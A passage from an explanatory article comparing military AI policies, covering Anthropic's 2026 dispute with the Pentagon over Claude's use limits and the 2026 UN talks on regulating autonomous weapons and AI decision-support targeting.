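Britain, Australia and NATO have broader policies on military AI. An article in The Cove compares their wording. One British document calls for "appropriate human oversight" and another for "meaningful human control". Under NATO's principles, "clear human responsibility shall apply". Australia's policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, follow a set of values and have controls in proportion to the risk. According to the article, Australia has not yet published a standard for commanders who have to approve a target that AI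 recommended.

Requirements for human judgement, oversight or control may differ less in practice than they sound. An officer who has 20 seconds and no video to assess a target could claim to have met any of them. A minimum amount of evidence for each approval would be easier to enforce, although the same minimum could not suit both intercepting an incoming missile and striking a man asleep at home.

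The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers military AI in general. Governments that endorse it agree that their own personnel should be able to audit these systems and that training should reduce automation bias. These commitments address the problems at Barisha and in al-Rawi's case quite directly, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not give victims access to the audits. Human Rights Watch criticizes such statements for vague language about "responsibility" that can obscure states' existing duties.

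| Rules or talks | Legal force | Autonomous weapons | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Yes | Partly |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Pentagon policy | Yes, mainly to promote them | Yes, mainly to promote it |
| British and Australian AI policies | Defence policy | Yes | Yes |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | Yes | Yes |
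| UN weapons convention talks | Undecided | Yes | No |
| UN exchanges, June 2026 | None | Part of the wider subject | Yes |

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The January 2026 strategy was a memo in which Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* says the strategy concentrated on warfighting, intelligence and the department's business operations. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology developers to try out new ways of fighting with AI. On 9 January, Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

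Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude, which barred the model from fully autonomous weapons and from mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The Cove writes that the government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, that a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and that an appeals court in Washington denied the company an emergency stay on 8 April. Both court rulings were interim and did not settle who was right.

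The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Elected governments make the law and command the armed forces, and a supplier's private rules could fail soldiers in the middle of a war. But "lawful" is a weak limit if the law barely covers a new technology and the customer decides in secret what is lawful. A company may also know better than its customer where its model is unreliable.

Even if Anthropic had won on every point, its two limits would not have kept Claude out of targeting. During the dispute, the military was using Claude inside Maven in the war with Iran. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply when a person gives the final approval, however brief the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* links the dispute to the directive's definitions of autonomy, which it says need an update.

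NSPM-11 increased the pressure on suppliers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. If suppliers give up their own limits, the military gains full control over how it uses their models, but it also has a harder time blaming a supplier for a use it insisted on.

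### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules.

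They did not succeed, and the conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed the effort, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

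Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC also urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states supported in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

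A large majority of governments could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention achieved less than they wanted. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind some of the main developers. It could still bind many of the countries that buy these weapons and make the weapons less acceptable.

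None of these proposals would cover software that only recommends targets. The UN arranged separate informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch focused its briefing for them on decision support. It called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place, including meaningful human control and the ability to trace how a system contributed to an attack.

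Armed forces that already depend on such software are unlikely to accept a moratorium, and they can argue that older methods also kill civilians by mistake. But its wording might allow software that only warns of a school near the target, because such a warning gives nobody a reason to attack. Governments could also require traceability without a moratorium, starting with a record of whether AI contributed to each strike.
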